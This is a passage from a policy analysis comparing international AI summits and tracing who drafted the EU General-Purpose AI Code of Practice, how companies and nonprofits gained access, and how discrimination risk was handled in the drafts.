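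Indian groups could also take part in the preparations. IT for Change, a nonprofit that works on technology and social justice, joined three consultations held by the chairs of the official working groups. On 17 February a research centre at National Law University Delhi and an international alliance on free expression and privacy held one of the largest official satellite events, with civil-society experts, regulators and companies. Global Network Initiative's *On the eve of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes its emphasis on voices from the Global South.

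This access did not extend to the most important meetings. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, complained that civil-society organisations were absent from the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of large technology companies attended. The organisers gave her panel the last session of the last day, in a distant room. Nadesalingam, in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, adds that Prime Minister Narendra Modi held a separate roundtable with chief executives but not one with universities. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* concludes that India created more ways for civil society to participate, but companies and states kept control of the agenda and the outcome.

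The Indian government had reason to avoid scrutiny of its record on rights, and was unlikely to invite its critics onto the main stage to discuss it. A report released for the summit, summarised in the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Enabled Hate and Repression as India Hosts AI Impact Summit 2026*, accused Modi's party of using generative AI to dehumanise religious minorities. It also accused government agencies of using opaque systems that shut people out of essential services and removed voters from electoral rolls. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle* links the sparse participation of Indian civil society to pressure on human-rights groups across the country.

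International rights groups sharply criticised the New Delhi summit. In Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026), Erika Guevara Rosas said strong engagement by civil society and affected communities had been "woefully absent from the start". She called the whole series of summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at producing binding protections. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital-rights group, objected that exhibitors displayed military and surveillance systems beside educational products while the organisers excluded people who wanted limits on such uses. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *India AI Summit* (2026) described the summit as part of a wider retreat from regulation, including the weakening of the EU AI Act under pressure from large technology companies.

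Published criticism of the New Delhi summit came mostly from rights advocates, but Alanoca and Okolo write that the main programme had sidelined both the safety and ethics communities. They describe the parallel events, which included AI Safety Connect and gatherings on participatory AI and Global South research, as increasingly formal meeting places for these communities. Nadesalingam, a lecturer with no evident tie to rights or safety groups, complained that the hosts of all three later summits had removed "Safety" from the title.

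Governments had largely settled the declaration before the New Delhi summit began. Officials circulated a revised draft to EU member states on 10 February, six days before the opening, and restricted its distribution (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026).

The final text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), does not contain the words "rights", "risk" or "safety". Under each of its seven pillars, the governments noted or recognised at least one voluntary platform, charter or set of principles. On security, they endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures" and recognised a collection of shared tools and benchmarks. The embassy lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as supporters. The Indian government magazine New India Samachar (2026) later counted 91 countries and organisations.

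The United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to endorse the Paris declaration, endorsed this one, as did China, Russia, Iran and Myanmar. Such different governments could probably agree because the text required little of them. Derechos Digitales still saw some value in the declaration because China and the United States, despite their rivalry, had both accepted a reference to the multilateral talks under way elsewhere. In one of the summit's separate commitments, organisations and governments agreed to improve tests of AI in under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*.

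### The three summits compared

| | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official theme | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Action, with five work streams | Impact, with seven pillars |
| Access for civil society | By invitation, in very small numbers | Wider invitations, a public consultation and many side events | Open attendance, little access to the main talks |
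| Rights in the text | General references to human rights and privacy | Human rights, jobs and market concentration | No mention of rights |
| Severe risks in the text | Weapons and loss of oversight, with thresholds to follow | General references to safety | No mention of risk or safety |
| Binding obligations | None | None | None |

Catastrophic-risk nonprofits got their most detailed wording in Seoul, and most of it was gone by the Paris summit. Rights-focused organisations had their best access in Paris, but a year later, in New Delhi, governments endorsed a declaration that did not mention rights. The New Delhi text was the weakest of the three for both groups, which suggests that the decline of the catastrophic-risk agenda did not make room for rights.

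Defenders of the crowding-out charge can reply that programme time also matters, and that Paris gave far more of it to work, public services and corporate power than Bletchley had. Their point holds for Paris, where union confederations attended and governments included jobs and market concentration in the statement. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, thought the summit's lasting importance was the chance to marginalise existential risk permanently, which he treated as a gain in itself.

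The New Delhi summit's pillars on social empowerment and on "democratizing" AI resources sound close to the rights agenda but mostly concern wider access to AI. More people could discuss fairness at New Delhi than at Bletchley, but few did so in front of ministers. In a keyword analysis in Tech Policy Press, terms such as "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries, while "innovation" and "growth" appeared throughout the agenda.

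Rights groups gained little when the British organisers' focus on catastrophe disappeared, because investors and company heads took the space in Paris and New Delhi. That focus could still have left rights groups with fewer places at Bletchley in 2023. The later summits cannot settle whether it did, because much else had also changed, including the American government, and each host had its own commercial and political aims. Across Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, however, the interests of governments and companies explain the results much better than rivalry between nonprofits does.

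### The Geneva summit of 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss communications office's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (BAKOM, 2026) lists two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The word "safe" thus returns to the stated aims after being absent from the New Delhi declaration. Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist and former director of the CERN laboratory, will coordinate the preparations.

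Rights were more prominent in the early plans for the Geneva summit. In November 2025, Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) reported that one focus would be human rights and fundamental rights. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), which announced the priorities in August 2026, did not mention them. Rights may still come up under "trustworthy" use. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported that in July the minister Albert Rösti had called for a people-centred approach and a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process.

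Preparations for Switzerland's AI summit began with an invitation-only roundtable of officials, academics, companies and civil society in April 2026. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) reports on the roundtable and on a separate call for input from the wider community. One of the roundtable's moderators was Thomas Schneider, who had defended the closed drafting group when he chaired the Council of Europe's treaty talks. Later consultations, called "Road to Geneva", are to be open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

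The Geneva summit will take place back-to-back with AI for Good, the annual conference of the UN's telecommunication agency, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. Alanoca and Okolo are wary of that conference, reporting that almost half of its speakers in 2025 came from technology companies and that the organisers censored Birhane on critical topics. They want civil-society organisations to help design the summit's agenda, and the hosts to help participants who cannot easily get a visa or afford the city.

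The Swiss government estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million francs and says sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or the political outcome. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*.

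## Who drafted the EU Code of Practice and who had access

While the hosts of the later summits were dropping catastrophic risk, the European Commission was preparing the Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting between July 2024 and July 2025 and chose independent experts to write the text. It admitted nonprofits to the working groups, whereas states had closed the Council of Europe's drafting group to them. It also gave model developers separate meetings with the experts.

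### From the call for participants to the final text

The AI Act gave model providers a stronger claim to take part than it gave nonprofits. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reproduces Article 56, under which the AI Office may invite model providers and national authorities "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and other industry "may support the process". The AI Office therefore had no legal duty to include nonprofits, though under the same article it must aim for a code that takes account of everyone's interests, including those of affected people.

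The European AI Office opened applications on 30 July 2024 and closed them on 25 August. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model providers, firms that build on their models, other industry bodies, civil society, copyright holders, academics and independent experts. Officials checked whether applicants were eligible. Alongside the call, they ran a written consultation, which drew almost 430 submissions.

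Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary, held online on 30 September. Corporate Europe Observatory counted nearly 400 approved organisations. The AI Office put the final number of stakeholders at more than 1,400 in a closing message, which CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces.

Participants could join one or more of four working groups. The first covered transparency and copyright for general-purpose models of every size. The other three covered only models with systemic risk. One dealt with identifying and assessing the risks, one with reducing them by technical means, and one with how a company should manage them internally. Each group had a chair or co-chairs, supported by vice-chairs. The AI Office selected these 13 people from experts who had applied, and they wrote the drafts.

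The chairs released the first draft on 14 November 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs based it on the consultation and a workshop with model providers. The working groups discussed it the following week, and participants had two weeks to comment in writing.

A second draft followed on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January, so much of the comment period fell over Christmas and New Year. In their introduction to the third draft, the chairs reported 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second (Digital Watch, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, about three weeks later than planned, and participants had until 30 March to respond. The chairs then prepared the final version, which the Commission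 published in July, more than two months after the date set in the Act.

Between drafts the chairs also met representatives of the member states and members of the European Parliament. The AI Office and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, had to assess whether the finished Code was adequate. If they had found it inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules instead. The chairs controlled the wording, but the officials they worked for could reject the Code, and companies could decline to sign it.

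### The 13 chairs and vice-chairs

IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced the Commission's announcement of the appointments, with a short biography of each person. The Commission said it had looked for expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance.

| Working group | Person and role | Position when appointed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, co-chair | Director, ELLIS Alicante Foundation |
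| | Alexander Peukert, co-chair | Law professor, Goethe University Frankfurt |
| | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair | Society lead at a Stanford research centre on AI models |
| | Céline Castets-Renard, vice-chair | Law professor, University of Ottawa |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald, chair | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna |
| | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
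| | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Independent systems designer, previously at the UK AI Safety Institute |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director, Mila |
| | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | Executive director, KIRA Center |
| | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | Doctoral candidate, University of Cambridge; co-founder of the UK AI Safety Institute |
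| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake, chair | Fellow at two Stanford centres, on cyber policy and on AI |
| | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security; previously deputy director, Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) |
| | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Doctoral candidate, Stanford University |

None of the 13 worked for a company that builds general-purpose models, although Zacherl had previously been at DeepMind. Four led the group on transparency and copyright. The other nine led the groups on systemic risk, where giving priority to one kind of danger could have affected the text most.

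Whether catastrophic-risk specialists dominated those nine depends on how one classifies them. Under a generous rule, a person counts on the catastrophic-risk side if much of their past or present work concerned the safety or governance of the most advanced models, and on the rights side if much of it concerned discrimination, rights or the accountability of technology companies. One person can count on both sides.

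Under this rule, six of the nine belong on the catastrophic-risk side. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and had warned publicly about loss of control, and Privitera was the report's lead writer. Rajkumar and Zacherl had helped build the British institute. Anderljung worked on regulating frontier AI development, and Ziosi worked on frontier AI standards.

Ziosi also counts on the rights side, because her doctoral work dealt partly with algorithmic bias and she founded AI for People, a nonprofit that promotes technology for the public good. The other is Schaake, who had worked on technology policy as a member of the European Parliament. At Bletchley Park, she chaired the roundtable on harms to society and signed the civil-society statement. Samwald and Reuel fit neither side clearly. The Commission described Samwald's research as using AI in science and medicine while keeping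 it safe and reliable, so some would count him as a seventh.

Stricter rules look only at the organisations where these people had worked:

| Rule | Catastrophic-risk side | Rights side |
|---|---|---|
| Much of the person's work concerned that side's issues | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| The person had held a post at a nonprofit on that side, at any time | 2 of 9 (Anderljung, Privitera) | 1 of 9 (Ziosi, if AI for People counts) |
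| The person's main post when appointed was at such a nonprofit | 1 of 9 (Privitera) | 0 of 9 |

The Commission listed GovAI among Anderljung's earlier posts. Treating it as his main employer would raise the last count to two.

The catastrophic-risk side has more of the nine places under every counting rule, but its lead varies from one person to four. The strictest rule best measures whether nonprofits as organisations obtained seats, and under it the lead is tiny. The generous rule better reflects which ideas were represented, and under it the lead is substantial, but it wrongly treats an interest in powerful models as a position in the quarrel between the two groups. For example, Oliver, who led the work on transparency, sat on the advisory panel for the safety report that Bengio and Privitera also worked on, but it would be wrong to call her a representative of a catastrophic-risk nonprofit.

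The job requirements explain much of the lead that catastrophic-risk specialists had over rights specialists. The AI Office needed people who knew how to test the most capable models, and relatively few specialists in discrimination or privacy do that work. But the Act's definition of systemic risk also covers fundamental rights, so experts in assessing harm to rights would have been just as relevant to the second working group. Without a list of unsuccessful applicants, outsiders cannot tell whether such experts were rejected or never applied.

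*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned that the Code would create overly prescriptive and "possibly dangerous" rules, and described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". Its author apparently cared less about the difference between a GovAI alumnus and a former MEP than about the absence of company representatives among the chairs.

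### Separate workshops for model providers

Providers of general-purpose AI models could also discuss the Code directly with the chairs in each of the four drafting rounds. The European Commission explained in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that they had this access because they would be the Code's main addressees. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, almost four weeks before the working groups met to discuss a draft. Before that workshop, other participants had had only the opening plenary and the written consultation.

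The discussions followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The European Commission promised all plenary participants high-level minutes and repeated the promise in December in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

On 30 April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that also monitors lobbying, published a joint investigation into the process. They had interviewed participants and analysed confidential lobbying papers. Their main finding was that tech companies "enjoyed structural advantages", Euronews reported. The reported workshop list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. Fifteen of the companies on it, nearly half, were American. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and according to the investigators' sources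 they never received the promised minutes.

Everyone else had to rely on meetings that left little room for discussion. Participants were muted and submitted questions beforehand through a polling platform, where others voted for them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 told the investigators that people could react to other speakers only with emojis. The deadline for requesting a speaking slot could pass before participants had seen the document under discussion.

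Nonprofits also found it hard to organise. Nicole Pfister Fetz, who heads the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants but did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up later to find possible allies.

Civil-society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own, and the European Commission announced in its notice of the third draft that the chairs planned to invite them to one. By then the Code had been through two rounds of changes. Van der Geest said that officials told those who attended to expect only minor changes, and concluded that the officials saw civil society's input as "secondary at best". Reporters Without Borders left the process. Other groups stayed because they feared that the Code would become weaker without them, even though their presence might make it look more legitimate.

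Companies disputed this account. In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google had a point about the numbers, since the reported list for the provider workshops included just over 30 companies, while about 350 other organisations took part in the process. However, attending a large plenary did little for those who could not speak in it, and developers could attend both the plenary and the workshops.

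Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the Commission denied giving technology companies more access than others. The denial is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcements, which described the workshops as an addition to the developers' part in the plenary. Perhaps officials meant that the developers' views carried no extra weight with the chairs. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain said the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", since the law had not required the AI Office to include civil society.

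The claim about the missing minutes relies on unnamed sources, and both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying. Their account of the workshops is much better supported, because the Commission had publicly announced the arrangement.

### Company pressure on the text

Because access does not prove influence, the investigators also compared companies' requests with changes to the drafts. The clearest case was copyright, where Google and Microsoft objected that earlier drafts would force them to prove their compliance. The third draft replaced a duty to check the copyright status of third-party datasets with a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". It also replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with a duty to make reasonable efforts against infringing output.

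The two companies also asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. These changes went in the direction the companies wanted, but the chairs may have had other reasons for them, since they had also received hundreds of written comments and had to keep within the Act. The identical wording makes it unlikely that the proposal came from one lobbyist acting alone.

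Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies helped to found, contributed to all four working groups and said that the final Code included most of its recommendations. This shows that written comments from outside groups could influence the Code, but Partnership on AI's corporate origins make its experience weak evidence of how well rights-focused organisations fared.

The companies' access grew as the deadline approached. In late June 2025 Euronews reported that the Commission would hold a workshop the following week to explain the "benefits of signing the Code". Nemitz and Oueslati wrote on 30 June that leading American companies had held bilateral meetings with the Commission and seen the latest text when others had not. A voluntary code has little effect if the main companies refuse to sign, so the Commission had a reason to accommodate them that it did not have for any nonprofit.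 The companies also had political help from the American mission to the EU, which had written to the Commission in April to oppose the Code.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

On 4 June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, about the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting. The complaint did not cover the provider workshops. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the two organisations said the Commission had not answered the follow-up questions from their investigation.

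The contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments. Handling the comments gave them some influence over what the chairs read.

The complainants pointed to the contractors' business ties. Wavestone had helped introduce Microsoft's Copilot assistant in French companies and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The investigators had also noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of CEPS.

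EU rules tell the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could impair its work. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He called them lawful but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view, and thought it important to know whether the contractors had declared them. Wavestone would not say what it had done for the AI Office, and the other two contractors did not respond.

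The Ombudsman does not appear to have published any decision on this complaint. In spring 2026 The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* described three open inquiries about AI, none of which concerned the consultants. One examined how the Commission oversees the writing of technical standards for AI. Corporate Europe Observatory had also complained about this, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Another, prompted by a complaint from a member of the European Parliament, examined possible gaps between the Code and the AI Act. The Ombudsman was therefore willing to look into AI policy at the request of these campaigners, but the allegation about the consultants remains unresolved.

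### The AI Office's safety unit

The officials who organised the process have also attracted suspicion. In March 2026, Bertuzzi claimed in MLex, a regulatory news service, that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. He added that the unit's "catastrophe-focused risk agenda" was gaining influence and could affect how the EU regulates companies. He described effective altruism as competing with a tradition of AI ethics based on human rights. MLex labelled the article as comment. Neither the Commission nor the officials concerned appear to have replied publicly.

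Later reporting only partly supports the claim. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico, describes a unit of 37 officials that had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, filled in. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official who had worked on telecoms policy, roaming prices and technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, so his career does not suggest that a movement placed him there.

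The AI Office has also hired outside specialists. 24 часа's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна*, which also relays Politico's reporting, names among them researchers from METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do. A regulator of such systems would want people with these skills whatever their philosophy. Few people have them, and some of those who do have studied or worked in organisations with effective-altruist funding. That background could affect which problems the office finds familiar and therefore investigates first.

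That possibility has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the unit gained its enforcement powers. It can demand information and access to models, order safety measures, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Bertuzzi's claim is more relevant to how the unit uses these powers than to the drafting of the Code. Nobody has published evidence that officials with such links influenced the choice of chairs in 2024, when Sioli was running the unit.

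### Which imbalance was larger

Companies had the larger advantage over civil society as a whole. Developers met the chairs privately in every round, while nonprofits got one workshop after the third draft. Companies could also refuse to sign the code. One participant from a nonprofit said that the large technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil-society organisations combined. Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) faced the same disadvantages as ARTICLE 19, and both contributed to the investigation that exposed them. Risto Uuk of FLI told the investigators that the Commission's attempt to be friendly to business was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech".

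Neither group of nonprofits had better access to meetings, but people who shared the catastrophic-risk groups' concerns held more of the expert posts responsible for writing the systemic-risk chapters. Supporters of the crowding-out charge can fairly argue that writing a text gives people more power than commenting on it, so holding six of the nine seats could outweigh attending any number of workshops.

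Two things count against that answer. The chairs gave way to companies on copyright, where none of the four leaders of that work came from the catastrophic-risk side, so company pressure could weaken a chapter without that side's help. Companies also resisted outside evaluation of their models and stricter duties to reduce risk, both of which catastrophic-risk nonprofits wanted. One nonprofit representative found that resistance mild compared with the fight over copyright, which suggests that the severe-risk provisions survived partly because they threatened the companies' business less.

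The two imbalances probably reinforced each other on discrimination. The chairs had created a weaker class of risks in the second draft, which allowed Google and Microsoft to ask them to move discrimination into it.

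## How the EU Code of Practice came to treat fundamental-rights risks

In the Code's safety and security chapter, the chairs set out which risks developers of the most powerful models must look for. The first draft, of November 2024, had large-scale discrimination on the main list, and the third, of March 2025, made it optional. The final text of July 2025 took a position between the two. The dispute was about a few words in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which determines what these developers must assess.

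### The first draft and CDT Europe's criticism

The chairs based the first draft on six principles, including alignment with EU law and values such as the Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to Digi-Con's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. In written comments, CDT Europe objected that the draft's list of risks put cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons at the top and discrimination last, and only in the narrow form of "large-scale illegal discrimination". The chairs had left invasions of privacy and sexual abuse imagery off the list.

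CDT Europe called this order "backwards". The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity, and CDT Europe thought the chairs had given too much weight to severity where the likelihood was unknown. It saw little evidence that current or imminent models made it much easier to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks than existing technology did. That judgement was about the models of late 2024 and might not hold for later ones. Researchers had already documented bias in models that people were using.

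CDT Europe also argued that companies would concentrate on whatever risks the Code named, and that money spent on speculative dangers would not be available for known ones, especially at small firms and open-source projects. This is a clear statement of the displacement claim, but CDT Europe was predicting the effect and had no example of it.

The chairs took a different approach to uncertainty, and one of the drafting principles in their third draft was that measures should be stricter for "uncertain risks of severe harm". People who follow that principle will give an unproven but possibly enormous danger a much higher priority than people who want evidence first, though both groups can care equally about discrimination.

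CDT Europe asked the chairs to add privacy, mass surveillance and sexual abuse imagery to the list of risks. It did not ask them to delete weapons or loss of control. It wanted the list either to rank risks by strength of evidence or to make clear that the order meant nothing. It also wanted the chairs to drop the words "large-scale", which might lead companies to neglect discrimination against small minorities, and "illegal", because EU law does not protect people on some grounds, such as social and economic status.

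It also worried that if the chairs defined the severe risks too broadly, companies might block legitimate speech. A filter against biological weapons could stop vaccine research, and a rule against persuasion could apply to an ordinary election campaign.

### The third draft

In March 2025 the chairs cut the compulsory list to four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. They moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks for "potential consideration".

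Under the third draft, companies committed to "selecting" which systemic risks were significant enough to assess further. CDT explained that for each of the four compulsory risks, a company had to define levels of danger, called risk tiers, and decide which level was unacceptable, but it did not have to do this for a risk it had not selected, such as discrimination. Outside assessors would examine only the risks the company had selected, and nothing obliged them to question the selection. The chairs told companies to consider other reasonably foreseeable risks, but to select them only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT thought this would encourage companies to avoid addressing those risks.

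The appendix covered much more than rights. The list that Tech Policy Press quotes includes major accidents, critical infrastructure, public health, the environment, the financial system and democratic processes, alongside privacy, free expression and sexual abuse imagery. The chairs moved rights there along with every other risk that they thought did not come from the special abilities of the most advanced models, including physical dangers that many catastrophic-risk nonprofits would take seriously.

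Only discrimination clearly fell from the main list of risks, though critics complained that the chairs had downgraded a whole group of protections. Privacy and sexual abuse imagery had not been on that list in the first draft. The drafts had always contained two classes of risk, and in March the lower class changed from "additional" to "optional". The chairs also kept a general safeguard in the preamble, where signatories recognised that a gap in the Code did not free them from the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

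### The chairs' argument

The chairs and vice-chairs of the three systemic-risk groups relied on the Act's requirement that a systemic risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which they treated as the core of the definition. They explained this in a statement issued with the final Code and posted on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They had always assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter. They asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

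On this reading, a harm that an older, weaker model would also cause falls under another part of the law, no matter how large the harm is.

The chairs gave two supporting arguments. They wrote in the third draft that the risks in the appendix were "better addressed" by the AI Act's rules for finished AI systems or by other EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. In an explainer published with the draft, they added that they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by using the kind of safety framework many companies already had.

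CDT examined the claim about other laws in detail and found gaps in each:

- **Rules for AI systems.** A product built on a powerful model may fall outside the Act's high-risk list altogether. If it is on the list, its maker must manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's own design, and it usually cannot change a bias inside somebody else's model.
- **Data protection law.** Authorities decide case by case whether a model contains personal data, so it is often unclear what the developer must do.
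- **The Digital Services Act.** Its duty to assess risks to rights applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that only sells a model has no such duty.
- **The Digital Markets Act.** It covers a few very large firms and does not require them to assess effects on rights.

The first of these gaps has since widened. EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The rules the chairs pointed to for discrimination by finished products do not yet apply.

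### The negotiators' letter

On 25 March 2025, negotiators of the AI Act objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. It was signed by Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act; Carme Artigas, who had led the work for the Spanish presidency of the Council; and six other legislators, including Axel Voss, the German conservative who had earlier borrowed FLI's definition of general-purpose AI. The signatories came from the centre-left, the centre-right, the liberals and the Greens.

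They wrote that they had never intended the assessment of risks to rights and democracy to be voluntary. In their view, the chairs had confused which models the strict rules cover with what the developers of those models must assess. A model can be covered because of its capabilities or its reach, meaning how widely people and businesses use it. Its developer, they said, must then assess every serious risk to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, under which a platform is covered because of its size and must then examine all the listed kinds of risk.

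The AI Act gives the rights groups some support. The Commission can designate a model partly because of its number of users, and the recitals describe systemic risks as growing with both capability and reach. CDT added that developers must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It also argued that the Commission may reject a technical standard that neglects fundamental rights, so it would be odd if a code could neglect them without consequence.

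The weakness in the negotiators' argument is that they quoted the part of the definition about reach and harm but did not explain what its opening words, "specific to the high-impact capabilities", would mean if all of a designated model's ordinary risks counted. Their account of their intentions deserves attention because they took part in the negotiations, but a court would give more weight to the text that Parliament and the Council adopted than to what individual negotiators later said about it.

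### Discrimination under each reading

Suppose that employers across the EU screen job applications with products built on one leading model, and that the model rates applicants who write in a regional dialect as less capable. If ten million dialect speakers apply in a year and the model wrongly marks down 4% of them, that affects 400,000 people. The figures are invented, but they show where the interpretations differ.

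On the negotiators' reading, the developer must assess the risk of discrimination because the model falls under the strict rules, discrimination harms a fundamental right, and the harm spreads through every product built on the model. This holds even if an older model had the same fault.

The chairs' reading is harder to apply, because "specific" can mean several things. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three possibilities.

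The narrowest reading is that the whole category of harm must be new to the most advanced models. This would exclude discrimination, because older models discriminate too. It would also exclude almost every other risk, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. The chairs cannot have meant this, since they kept cyber offence and manipulation on the compulsory list.

A more workable version compares levels of risk. If an older model also marked down four dialect speakers in a hundred, the new model adds nothing, so the risk is not systemic even though 400,000 people are harmed. If the new model marks down seven in a hundred, the number rises to 700,000, and the increase could make the risk systemic. Hacker and colleagues think this version fits the Act best. One awkward result, which they call a moving target, is that a risk can stop being systemic merely because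 newer models appear, even if the harm and the number of people using the old model stay the same.

The broadest version requires only that the harm come from an ability that advanced models have, such as writing text, even if weaker models have it too. Discrimination would then qualify easily. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition like this but conclude that the law does not support it. The Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as particular to the most advanced models, and the Act measures them by benchmarks and computing power.

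Even scholars who dislike the chairs' reading accept much of it as law. But comparing levels of risk requires evidence, and the evidence on bias is mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite work showing that further training can reduce some explicit bias, meaning openly prejudiced answers. Other work suggests that implicit bias, which appears only in how a model treats people, grows with size in two well-known families of models. CDT cites a similar finding from a study of African American English, in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. Privacy risks may also grow with size, because larger models memorise more of their training data, including personal data.

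Wider use also increases the number of people harmed. At the same error rate, an older model with a tenth of the users would have harmed 40,000 people instead of 400,000. Hacker and colleagues cite wider use and greater trust as reasons why discrimination is a particular risk of the most advanced models. People mostly choose a model because it is good at many things, so its popularity is hard to separate from its capability, even if the chairs could reply that the two are not the same.

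For these reasons, the chairs' reading does not justify letting companies choose whether to assess the risk of discrimination. It is a good reason to test whether that risk grows with capability, which only an assessment can show.

### The joint civil-society letter

A group of 16 organisations and individuals wrote to Virkkunen within days of the negotiators doing so. The signatories in the version CDT Europe published as *Civil society's urgent warning* include ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the 5Rights Foundation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, as well as Pour Demain and The Future Society. FLI is not among them.

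They focused on the third draft's practical effects. They argued that it let a company pick risks from a list, whereas the earlier drafts had it investigate what risks its model carried. Outside evaluators would see only the risks the company had picked. The company could also refuse to tell firms building on its model about a risk it had not picked, leaving them to find and fix the problem themselves.

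The signatories also answered the chairs' supporting arguments. They wrote that risks to rights do arise inside models, through the choice of training data and later adjustment, so a developer is often best placed to deal with them. The chairs' explainer had cited nine existing company frameworks, from firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The signatories wrote that only one, which they did not name, set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination.

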